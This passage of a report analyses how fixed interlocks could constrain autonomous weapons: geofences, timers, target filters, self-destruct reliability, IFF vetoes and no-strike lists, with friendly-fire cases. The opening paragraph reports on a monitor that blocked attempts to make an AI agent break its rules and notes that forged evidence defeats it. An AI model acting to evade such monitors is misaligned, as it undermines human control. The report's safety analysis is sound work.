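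In simulation, the full monitor stopped every attempt to get the agent to break its rules and produced no false alarms. With any one or two of its three checks alone, a substantial share of the attempts got through. Kekatos and colleagues also state that the monitor cannot establish intent. It can refuse to allow ammunition to be carried under the medical marking, because that is improper whatever the reason. But it cannot determine whether the act is perfidy, a war crime that involves betraying an enemy's trust in protected status, because that depends on intent. The monitor's protection also fails if someone can forge the evidence it reads.

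*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "legal interlock" for AI agents in general. A military planner would write an ordinary operation order and pair some of its paragraphs with fixed rules on the area, the period and the classes of target. Dedicated hardware in the vehicle would apply those rules even without a radio link, and the vehicle's authority would lapse at the limits they set. Machine learning could turn a permission into a refusal, but never the reverse. This is the right arrangement for a learned veto, but a rule about classes of target still depends on whatever classifies the target.

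Blycha and colleagues use an imaginary search-and-rescue drone as their worked example and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. In their approach, the commander and the legal officer still judge distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies a related method to autonomous systems generally, using a separate program to enforce formally written social, legal and ethical rules.

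Arkin has meanwhile turned to testing weapons before they are deployed. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he, Wagner and colleagues reuse the convoy scenario and plan to score a weapon's behaviour across many simulated variants of a mission. On their proposed scale, 0 means that the planned use is illegal and 1 means that it meets a minimum set by a military lawyer. The score would help a commander decide whether to use the weapon, but it would not stop a particular attack.

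### Enforcing a judgement already made

An interlock may not need to check whether a target is lawful. The ICRC stresses that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the US Law of War Manual likewise holds humans primarily responsible for attacks. On this view, a commander could study a stretch of road, conclude that any armoured vehicle on it before noon will be a lawful target, and launch the munition. The interlock would only have to prevent the munition from attacking outside that stretch of road or after noon.

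This avoids much of the regress, because a person makes the legal judgement and the device checks two measurable limits. Zurek and colleagues describe the human decision as moving earlier, to before the launch. The commander stays responsible and has to know how reliable the weapon is, predict roughly how it will behave, and allow for likely enemy countermeasures.

The weakness is that the judgement can go out of date. Suppose vehicles like the bus stop being lawful targets at random moments, after an hour on average. The chance that a judgement is wrong $t$ minutes after the commander made it is then

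$$1 - e^{-t/60}.$$

This is about 15% after ten minutes and 1.7% after one minute. To keep it below one in a thousand, the munition would have to strike within 3.6 seconds. This source of error is far smaller for tanks, because a tank remains a military vehicle for the whole flight, though its crew may still surrender.

The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment anyone can assess it. Users must therefore judge in advance every strike that could happen, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC maintains that this requires context-specific human judgement, which people may not delegate to a machine. It considers such judgement possible only under tight limits, including a restriction to objects that are military by nature, and wants a treaty to impose them.

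Other states, including the United States and Russia, have argued that existing law is enough because it already applies to every weapon and commanders already answer for how they use one. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to select a target after launch. Some lawyers similarly hold that people can exercise meaningful control through the decisions they make before activating a weapon. A speaker in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argued that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and that the risk lies in how people develop, test and limit them.

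Both sides accept that legal duties fall on people, but they disagree about how precisely a person must foresee each strike. They would probably agree about an enemy tank in an empty desert. The ICRC has the better argument about the bus, because nobody can know at launch who will be aboard half an hour later.

### Conditions that can rule an attack out

An interlock can still enforce some necessary conditions, which must hold for an attack to be lawful. If one fails, the interlock can block the attack without settling any other legal question. No fixed check comes close to providing a sufficient condition for the bus, which would guarantee that the attack was lawful.

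*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses a similar division to score language models in simulated conflicts. It counts any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of the law. Strikes on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses fall into a grey zone, where someone has to assess proportionality.

| Legal rule | What a fixed check can enforce | What still needs judgement |
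|---|---|---|
| Military objective | The position and time are within the commander's limits | Whether the object still has a military use, and whether destroying it offers an advantage |
| Surrender and wounds | Nothing reliable | Whether a person has surrendered or can still fight |
| Proportionality | The aim point is far enough from mapped buildings for the size of the warhead | Who is nearby, and whether the harm would be excessive |
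| Precautions | The operator's consent has not expired, and a cancellation blocks the attack | Whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target |

The limits in the first row are necessary in a weaker sense than the law's own requirements. The Protocol does not forbid attacking a tank just because it is outside a box that a commander drew on a map. But the commander has not assessed attacks outside the box, so a strike there would lack the human judgement that the law requires.

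If the commander had approved attacks on the road until 08:00, these checks would block an attack on the bus on its normal route at 09:00, but an attack at 07:30, with wounded soldiers aboard, could pass every check.

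## Can limits on place, time and type of target stand in for that judgement?

An interlock could have blocked the attack on the bus carrying wounded soldiers if the approval had expired at 07:00 or covered only armoured vehicles. How well such limits work depends mostly on how fast conditions in the area change, and on whether the weapon can reliably make itself harmless when the approval expires.

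### How each limit works

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, calls for states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that can destroy or disable themselves.

A gate enforces a geographic boundary by comparing a navigation fix with a shape on a map. It should test the point where the warhead will land, which in a shallow dive may be hundreds of metres ahead of the munition. It also needs a margin for navigation error. If the error across the boundary has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the gate rejects any point within 30 metres of the edge, a point that only just passes has about a 1 in 740 chance of being outside. In a square area one kilometre across, this margin excludes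 about 12% of the area. If an opponent jams satellite navigation, the gate has no fix and has to stay closed.

A timer is simpler. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in half an hour, so the designer's main decision is when to start it. If a commander studies pictures of an area 20 minutes before launch and the crew starts a 30-minute timer at launch, the munition may attack using information that is 50 minutes old. The crew can avoid this by loading a fixed expiry time, counted from when the commander last looked at the pictures.

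A cap on the number of attacks matters for a gun that fires repeatedly or for a group of munitions. A counter in the firing circuit can enforce the cap in a gun, and the crew can enforce it for single-use munitions by launching no more than the permitted number. The cap limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, though it does not make any one attack less likely to be wrong. If a recogniser mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier, it will probably do the same with every bus of that model, but a cap of two attacks would spare ten buses in a convoy of twelve.

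A target-class filter lets the weapon attack only objects whose sensor readings match a permitted type. If nothing matches before the time runs out, self-neutralization has to make the munition harmless.

### Weapons that already use these limits

Brimstone is a British missile for attacking armoured vehicles, and it carries a millimetre-wave radar. A pilot could fire the original version at an area without choosing a particular vehicle. The missile began searching only when it reached a preset zone, compared the radar returns with stored signatures, and destroyed itself if it found no match. The Royal Air Force later added a laser seeker because the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to pick out the target.

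Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for radar signals. It can circle for hours. It dives at a transmitter that matches a type in its library and destroys itself if it finds none.

Sensor-fuzed artillery shells work on a much smaller scale. The German SMArt 155 shell releases two submunitions. Each descends by parachute while its infrared and millimetre-wave sensors scan a circle up to about 200 metres across. If the readings match an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug at it from above. If it finds no match, it is supposed to destroy itself.

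Armed forces usually add other precautions. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always supervised by an operator who can intervene. The good record of some of these weapons is therefore partly due to where and how people have used them, as well as to the limits built into them.

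### When a target filter is a fixed check

A filter for radar signals can be fully deterministic. A receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse interval, and compares each with a permitted range, so an engineer can write down every combination that passes. A magnetic filter likewise compares the strength and duration of a disturbance with set thresholds.

A filter that accepts whatever an image classifier labels a tank is not a fixed check, because the label comes from the learned component.

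| Target and sensor | What the filter compares | Is it a fixed check? | Civilian objects that might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar, by its signal | Frequency and pulse timing with permitted ranges | Yes | A civilian radar with a similar signal |
| Vehicle, by its magnetic field | Strength and duration with thresholds | Yes | A bus or lorry |
| Armoured vehicle, by heat and radar return | Several measurements with stored values | Only if the rule is short enough to analyse | Heavy machinery with a hot engine |
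| Tank, by camera | A neural network's score with a threshold | No | Anything that the network misclassifies |

Brimstone's original filter belongs in the third row. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, but a vehicle's radar return changes with its angle, its load and any netting over it, so nobody could easily list every object that would match. Hand-written software, like a network, can be too complex to analyse completely. Filters that recognise radars may also move down the table. Modern radars change frequency and pulse pattern to avoid recognition, and a designer who trains a network to recognise them puts the learned component back into the filter.

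A fixed check can also measure the wrong property, as the magnetic filter does when it accepts a bus as a target. A filter is useful as an interlock if engineers can analyse it and few civilian objects share the property it measures. Filters that detect radar signals come closest to meeting both conditions, although they could still accept the radar at an airport near the front line.

### What the mine treaty expects of self-neutralization

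A munition that finds no target still carries a live warhead. Treaties on mines and cluster munitions address this problem and distinguish three remedies. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* defines self-destruction as automatic destruction of the munition and self-neutralization as a mechanism that makes it inoperable. This definition of self-neutralization is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report. Self-deactivation occurs when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently.

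The Protocol's Technical Annex sets two performance figures for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- with self-deactivation as a back-up, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If the two mechanisms fail independently, and self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up has to work in 99% of the remaining mines:

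$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

Self-destruction needs a chain of parts to work, while self-deactivation needs only a battery to go flat, which is a good physical argument that the two fail independently. But a mine with a flat battery still contains explosive, so it meets the second figure without being safe to pick up.

The Protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have effective self-destruction or self-neutralization, with a back-up, "to the extent feasible", but it gives no figures. The ICRC wants similar mechanisms in any autonomous weapon that its user cannot supervise and switch off.

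### The M85 in Lebanon

Cluster munitions provide the best evidence of how well self-destruct mechanisms work in war. The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs 292 grams. According to Human Rights Watch, an artillery shell releases 49 or 63 of them, depending on the model. Unlike most earlier bomblets, the M85 has a slow-burning charge as a back-up for its impact fuze. The charge burns for 15 seconds and should then detonate the bomblet, normally five to seven seconds after it lands.

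*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study published by Norwegian People's Aid, compared the M85 bomblet's claimed reliability with what clearance teams found. Many states and the manufacturer put its failure rate below 1%, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%. A bomb-disposal expert who worked near Basra usually saw two or three unexploded bomblets per shell, and sometimes four. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a clearance team searched several M85 sites above and below ground, and counted empty shells to work out how many bomblets had fallen.

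| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site CBU 804 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Site CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Site CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These samples are small, and they are biased upwards because a site could enter the study only if someone had reported duds there, but that bias cannot explain the gap. If the true rate were 1% and bomblets failed independently, only about one in 40,000 of the shells that left at least one dud would have left six or more. King and colleagues also left out shells that failed to open properly, including three at the third site that scattered another 43 duds. According to Inter Press Service, Chris Clark, who managed the UN's mine-clearance programme in southern Lebanon, put the average failure rate lower, at 6% or more, which is still at least six times the claimed rate.

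The design explains much of the difference. As the bomblet spins out of the shell, a ribbon unscrews its striker and a slide moves into the armed position. The slide's movement also ignites the delay charge. If the ribbon tears, or another bomblet dents the slot so that the slide sticks, neither the impact fuze nor the back-up can work. King and colleagues count at least 20 possible causes of failure before either is operative. Even in a fully armed bomblet, both mechanisms use the same detonator.

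Let $a$ be the chance that a bomblet fails to arm, $i$ the chance that the impact fuze of an armed bomblet fails, and $s$ the chance that the back-up then fails too. The dud rate is

$$a + (1-a)\,i\,s.$$

With invented values of 10% for both $i$ and $s$, only 1% of armed bomblets would be duds. But if 9% of all bomblets never armed, the total dud rate would be 9.9%, and even a perfect back-up could not bring it below 9%. Failure to arm is a common-cause failure that the designers built into the arming sequence.

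Testing did not reveal the problem well, although few trials were needed. By the rule of three, about 300 bomblets without a dud, or six or seven shells, are enough to show a failure rate below 1%. But testers usually fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works best and the back-up is rarely needed. They also used sound ammunition and crews who were not under stress. Even so, Norwegian and British tests had already found rates above 1%.

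A munition that fails to self-destruct has not necessarily reached a safe state either. Norwegian People's Aid describes tests in which researchers put unarmed duds, which manufacturers sometimes called "non-hazardous", in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling. In those tests, 19.4% of the M85s exploded.

Norwegian People's Aid campaigned against cluster munitions, which may be a reason to question its choice of evidence, but the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment and a former British Army bomb-disposal officer helped write the study, and it documents the duds with photographs. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* does go further than data from one mechanical design can support when it denies that any submunition can achieve a 1% dud rate in combat. An electronic mechanism with its own power supply and means of disabling the warhead would avoid the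 M85's main weakness, though it might have others.

### Design rules in the cluster munitions treaty

Before the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), some states wanted to exempt any bomblet that could destroy itself, or any with a failure rate below a fixed limit such as 1%. The study of the M85 informed the negotiations, and the treaty did not exempt bomblets merely because they had self-destruct mechanisms, as Norwegian People's Aid recounts. Article 2(2)(c) instead exempts a munition only if it meets all of these conditions:

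- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The list contains no failure rate. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions and examine their circuits, but King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately verify compliance with a percentage failure rate. In this respect the treaty resembles design-based assurance. The treaty also limits the damage when the mechanisms fail. If a tenth of the submunitions became duds, shells carrying two each would leave an average of one dud per five shells, while shells carrying 49 each would leave about five duds per shell.

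The SMArt 155 fits the exemption. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it does not fit because it releases 40 small warheads. Its manufacturer claimed that fewer than 1% would remain hazardous. After attacks in Yemen from 2015 onwards, investigators found some of these warheads unexploded, including some still attached to the canisters that should have released them. A warhead that never separates may never start the sequence its self-destruction depends on, as in an M85 with a stuck slide. These finds show that sensor-fuzed weapons can leave duds, but they do not give a failure rate because nobody counted the warheads that worked.

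Judging by the M85, a loitering munition's self-neutralization should not depend on the parts that carry out an attack. If the recogniser's computer has crashed, a separate timer should still be able to disable the fuze. An electronic fuze can help by letting its firing capacitor drain when power stops, so that a flat battery leaves the fuze unable to fire. The explosive would remain, and someone would still have to clear it.

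### How the commander's judgement goes out of date

A judgement about a whole area goes out of date much as one about a single bus does. Suppose the commander has checked an area and found no civilian vehicles in it. The judgement can become wrong when one arrives. Let $r$ be the average number of arrivals per square kilometre per hour, $A$ the area and $t$ the time since the check. If vehicles arrive at random and independently, the chance that at least one has arrived is

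$$1 - e^{-rAt}.$$

This assumes that nobody leaves and that arrivals are proportional to the area. If traffic enters only from outside, arrivals would depend more on the length of the boundary.

| Area | Time since the check | Arrivals per km² per hour | Chance that a civilian vehicle has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 10 minutes | 0.06 | 1.0% |
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 0.06 | 3.0% |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 0.06 | 11% |
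| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 0.6 | 70% |

Even the last row describes a quiet place, where one vehicle arrives per square kilometre every 100 minutes. Keeping the chance at 1% there would require the weapon to strike within about 15 seconds of the check. Because the three quantities multiply, a commander can make up for a larger area with a shorter time, but cannot do much about heavy traffic, and in a city the chance is close to 100% almost at once.

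These figures show how long the commander's picture of the area stays accurate. They aren't the probability of a wrong attack, because the weapon must also find the vehicle and accept it as a target. A target-class filter reduces that risk. In the last row, if the filter passes only one in 100 civilian vehicles, the chance that a vehicle able to trigger an attack has arrived falls from 70% to 1.2%.

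The same calculation shows why the existing weapons rely on different limits. At the higher rate in the table, a sensor-fuzed submunition that scans 0.035 square kilometres and strikes within two minutes of the check would meet an arrival about once in 1,400 uses. A radar-seeking munition that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours would meet about 120 arrivals. It therefore depends almost entirely on its filter, which works in this case because ordinary cars and buses do not transmit radar signals.

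The filter helps much less with proportionality. If a family parks beside an enemy radar, the radar still matches the filter, even though the expected harm to civilians may now be excessive. Only a smaller area, a shorter time or someone watching can address that. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, as well as limit their targets.

These limits do not correct a judgement that was wrong at the start. If the commander misread a refugee camp as a barracks, a tight boundary would keep the munition over the camp.

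### Objects that are military by nature

Tanks, warships, military radars and fighter aircraft are military objectives by nature, unlike the requisitioned bus. The ICRC gives two reasons for restricting autonomous weapons to such objects. The first is that the objects' contribution to military action changes less between activation and strike, so a judgement made in advance is more likely to hold. The second is that they are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. A weapon that is set to detect the utility trucks soldiers have borrowed may well be triggered by similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

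The main objection is that the restriction would make autonomous weapons less useful militarily. Armies carry much of their fuel and ammunition in ordinary lorries, which can be lawful targets, and an autonomous weapon could not choose them. A person could still select a lorry and guide a weapon to it, so the restriction would be the greatest disadvantage where operators cannot keep a link to their weapons.

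Even a tank's status can change. Destroying one that its crew has abandoned may offer no military advantage, and the ICRC claims only that the status of such objects varies less. The case for the restriction is still strong, because it rules out the targets for which limits on place and time work worst.

Diplomats have moved away from restricting use to objects that are military objectives by nature. According to Article 36 (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, the expert group's text in early 2025 addressed this restriction. By December 2025 the rolling text used only the phrase "military objects", which could arguably include the bus while it carried troops. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that the 2026 draft elements had dropped the "by nature" restriction, says this significantly undermines the elements' effectiveness,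 and proposes a sentence to restore it.

The expert group's chair told a meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations transcript, 2026). In November, a conference of the treaty's member states left open whether any future rules would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

If states adopted the restriction, designers could enforce it for radars with a fixed check, but no equally simple measurement identifies a tank parked under a camouflage net with its engine off.

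## Can friend-or-foe signals and no-strike lists veto an algorithm's choice?

A gate can prevent some of the worst mistakes without being able to recognise an enemy tank. It can use identification friend or foe (IFF) to block an attack on a target that identifies itself by radio as friendly, and a no-strike list of stored coordinates to block an attack aimed at a protected building. Either check can veto an attack that a learned recogniser has requested, but passing both doesn't mean the attack is right.

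### A coded challenge and a coded reply

IFF became necessary in the Second World War, when radar began to detect aircraft at ranges where nobody could see their markings. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993), in *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress, describes how it works:

1. An interrogator on a ship, aircraft or missile battery sends a coded challenge towards a radar contact.
2. A transponder on the aircraft checks the code. It ignores an invalid challenge, because any reply would reveal the aircraft's position.
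3. If the challenge is valid, the transponder sends a coded reply.
4. The interrogator matches the reply to the radar contact and marks it as a friend.

In Mode 4, the encrypted version that Western forces used for decades, the challenge carries up to 32 coded pulses. The reply is three pulses that begin after one of 16 possible delays. If the correct delay depends on the challenge, an enemy transmitter that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and about a 1 in 65,500 chance of being right four times in a row. Replaying a recorded genuine reply works better than guessing, and the defence is to change the codes so often that a recording is soon useless.

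Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, has stronger encryption. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge sent before firing, which a transponder answers even in standby, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office.

A valid reply identifies a friend, but silence may come from an enemy, an airliner without military codes, or a friend whose transponder is broken, jammed or switched off. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* notes that question-and-answer systems in general identify only friends with compatible, working equipment. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had deliberately turned off their IFF over enemy territory in Vietnam because they feared that a reply would give them away.

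### What silence is worth

Suppose that $F$ friendly and $H$ hostile aircraft are in the air, that a fraction $s$ of the friends fail to reply, and that no hostile aircraft can imitate a reply. The share of silent aircraft that are friendly is then

$$\frac{sF}{sF + H}.$$

If there are 90 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft, and the identification equipment on friendly aircraft fails 2% of the time, then on average 1.8 friendly aircraft and all 10 hostile ones will be silent. About 15% of the silent aircraft are therefore friendly.

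| Friendly aircraft per hostile one | Friends that fail to reply | Silent aircraft that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 9 | 2% | 15% |
| 9 | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 99% |

The last row uses a ratio from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared some 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. At that ratio, the friendly share falls back to 15% only if no more than about one friend in 22,000 fails to reply.

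Armed forces treat aircraft that do not reply to IFF differently depending on what they are defending. According to *Who Goes There*, US Navy fighters protecting an aircraft carrier in wartime assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show otherwise, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Forces defending a large area have further layers of defence behind them, so they assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly. An IFF gate cannot settle which assumption applies. It should block attacks on aircraft that reply, and its designer should not let it treat silence as permission to fire.

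### Why these checks make good gates

A friend-or-foe check compares a radio reply with an expected code, and a no-strike check compares the target's position with a listed one. Both rules are deterministic and use evidence from outside the neural network that recognises targets. Poor light may confuse that network, but it does not change an aircraft's reply or a hospital's coordinates.

IFF is less useful to a loitering munition than to an air-defence battery, because few trucks or tanks carry a transponder. An interrogator also needs secret codes, and an opponent could recover them from a munition that failed to explode. The crew could reduce this risk by loading codes that expire at the end of the flight. A no-strike list contains fewer secrets and needs only some memory and a reliable position fix.

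### Friendly fire despite IFF

Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March after the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In a report summarised by FlightGlobal (2004), the British defence ministry suspected that the Tornado's IFF had lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The aircraft should also have been able to identify itself in Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery, according to Energy Daily. A complete power failure would probably have disabled Mode 1 too, but without the codes the battery could not have used a reply anyway.

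A battery mistook the second aircraft, an American F/A-18, for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it concluded that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. The roughly 60 batteries in the field had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million failure could be expected to occur more than once. The batteries also operated largely automatically, and the Board wanted operators to have more control.

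In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea. The German defence ministry said the crew could not identify the drone and that no ally had claimed it when asked. Both missiles fell into the sea because of technical faults, so the drone survived.

The American cruiser Gettysburg had an IFF interlock when it fired at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three similar cruisers, describes the interlock in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before each missile shot, the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge, and the missile system will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. Eyer writes that software faults left some Mode 5 replies stuck inside the ship's combat system. One operator had received a valid reply from the first jet. The ship then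 shut down much of its radar for helicopter operations, and when the radar detected the jet again, the crew labelled it an incoming missile.

The first missile destroyed the jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Eyer wrote before the Navy published its investigation, which confirmed much of this account. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, and the sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working. The fault also affected other kinds of ship, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system. Ten years earlier, the Pentagon's test office had found that both this system and Patriot needed to make better use of lethal interrogation.

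People could also have stopped the attack. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention the IFF faults.

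At least two more cases followed in the 2026 war with Iran. In March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The full investigation is still under way.

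| Aircraft | What happened to the IFF veto | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | The transponder had probably lost power, and the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes | Faulty, and in one mode absent |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | Mode 4 performed badly throughout the campaign | Probably faulty |
| American MQ-9, 2024 | The ship received no usable identification | Absent |
| American F/A-18, 2024 | Valid replies did not reach the firing decision, and the crew missed spoken warnings | Faulty, with warnings ignored or unheard |
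| American F-15Es, March 2026 | Not established | Unknown |
| American F-16, December 2026 | Under investigation | Unknown |

There is no evidence that anyone deliberately overrode a valid reply in the four earlier cases. The replies were missing or lost, and a veto triggered by a reply does nothing when none arrives. By contrast, an arming lock normally stays closed if its sensor breaks.

A designer could make the IFF veto more like an arming lock by adding a self-test. The ship could challenge a test transponder every few seconds through the same software, and close the gate if the reply did not arrive. This would reveal a dead link quickly, though it could miss a fault that delays only some replies. It would also stop the ship from defending itself whenever the test failed, so a captain under missile attack might accept a loud warning from the self-test but refuse to let it close the gate.

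### How a no-strike list blocks an attack

A no-strike list records places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Each entry needs at least a position and a size. The gate measures the distance $d$ from the aim point to the centre of the site and blocks the attack if

$$d \le r + w + m,$$

where $r$ is the radius of the site, $w$ the distance at which the warhead can cause serious harm, and $m$ a margin for position errors. Take a hospital with a radius of 60 metres and a warhead that is dangerous out to 50 metres. If the stored position and the munition's own position each have a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the errors are independent, the combined figure is about 14 metres. A margin of three times that gives a blocked circle about 150 metres in radius.

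The margin covers only small errors. If the stored coordinates are 500 metres out, the gate protects the wrong building, and if a building is missing from the list, the gate does not protect it. A list also cannot protect an ambulance on the road, because the ambulance has no fixed position. The invented loitering munition described earlier makes ten wrong attacks inside its permitted area in 10,000 sorties. If four of those attacks would hit protected buildings and the list correctly records 95% of such buildings, the list prevents 3.8 attacks on average and leaves 6.2 of the ten.

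A database check can fail because the entry itself is wrong, as happened in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away, but had used an unsuitable method to work out the office's position from street addresses. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that the embassy had moved in 1996 and that none of the databases used to check targets contained its new location. Reviewers had compared the target's coordinates with the same faulty information, so they could not find the mistake. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target with colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

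On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was correctly on the no-strike list, but US Central Command's inquiry found that the crew had taken off early without the list, and that a failed data link then kept them from receiving it in flight. They had the correct coordinates for their intended target, but the aircraft had moved off its usual path to avoid a possible missile, and its sensor pointed at an open field. The crew then picked out the hospital because it resembled the description of the target. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its list. Nobody there noticed the match, though a computer could have found it in a fraction of a second.

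The worst recent case is the strike on a primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) reports that it was the deadliest known strike of the war. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That newsletter relays a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said an internal review blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

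The most relevant detail for a no-strike list comes from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), the Russian state outlet RT's summary of another Bloomberg article. It reports that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that a supposed naval facility was a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool not connected to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders. Σγούρδου (2026), summarising a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, adds that military staff ignored warnings that the database information was old.

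This account rests on unnamed officials and comes partly through partisan outlets. The Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and President Trump has said he has seen nothing to convince him that the missile was American. But if the account is right, a no-strike list drawn from the official database would have contained the same error as the target list. An automatic gate would have found no conflict between the two lists and let the attack through. A second copy of the no-strike list would not prevent this kind of common-cause failure.

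An age limit on target records might help. The gate could block any attack on a fixed target whose record nobody has checked within, say, 90 days, which only requires comparing two dates. In Minab, this would have turned the reported warnings into a block until someone looked at the site again. Staff in a hurry might still renew hundreds of records without looking, so the gate can't ensure that anyone checks carefully.

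The launcher could withhold power from any munition that does not hold a complete, digitally signed and current no-strike list. That would prevent a repeat of the missing list at Kunduz, but people would still have to identify protected sites such as schools and record their positions correctly.

### Who may override a veto

The learned component should have no means of overriding either veto. The harder dispute is whether a person should.

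One reason to forbid operators from overriding a valid friendly reply is that people most want to do so when they are most likely to be wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how shooters who feel in greater danger need less evidence before they fire. Another reason is that a valid reply probably comes from a friend. Suppose that two of the ten hostile aircraft in the earlier example can imitate the code. About 88 friends still reply, so a replying aircraft is 44 times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. To reach even odds, an operator would need other evidence that is 44 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. A flight path straight towards the ship would not be enough, because returning friends fly that way too.

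Commanders answer that a veto can also cause deaths. *Who Goes There* argues that beyond a certain point, stricter measures against friendly fire raise total casualties, because more enemies survive to attack. Another Defense Science Board task force, on combat identification, describes a similar trade-off between attacking a dangerous enemy and sparing friends. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft but contributed almost nothing to air defence. Some critics alleged that strict identification rules in that war let an Iraqi fighter escape and shoot down an American jet, though the Pentagon believed at the time that a ground-based missile had hit it.

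Those examples concern rules that forbid firing at aircraft in general, or at any aircraft not proved hostile. A rule that forbids firing only at aircraft that give a valid friendly reply is much narrower, and does no harm unless an enemy can produce such a reply. An enemy with captured codes can, but changing the codes for everyone is a better remedy than letting each crew decide which replies to disbelieve. Until every unit has the new codes, some enemy aircraft will get through, and some friendly aircraft with old codes will fail to give a valid reply.

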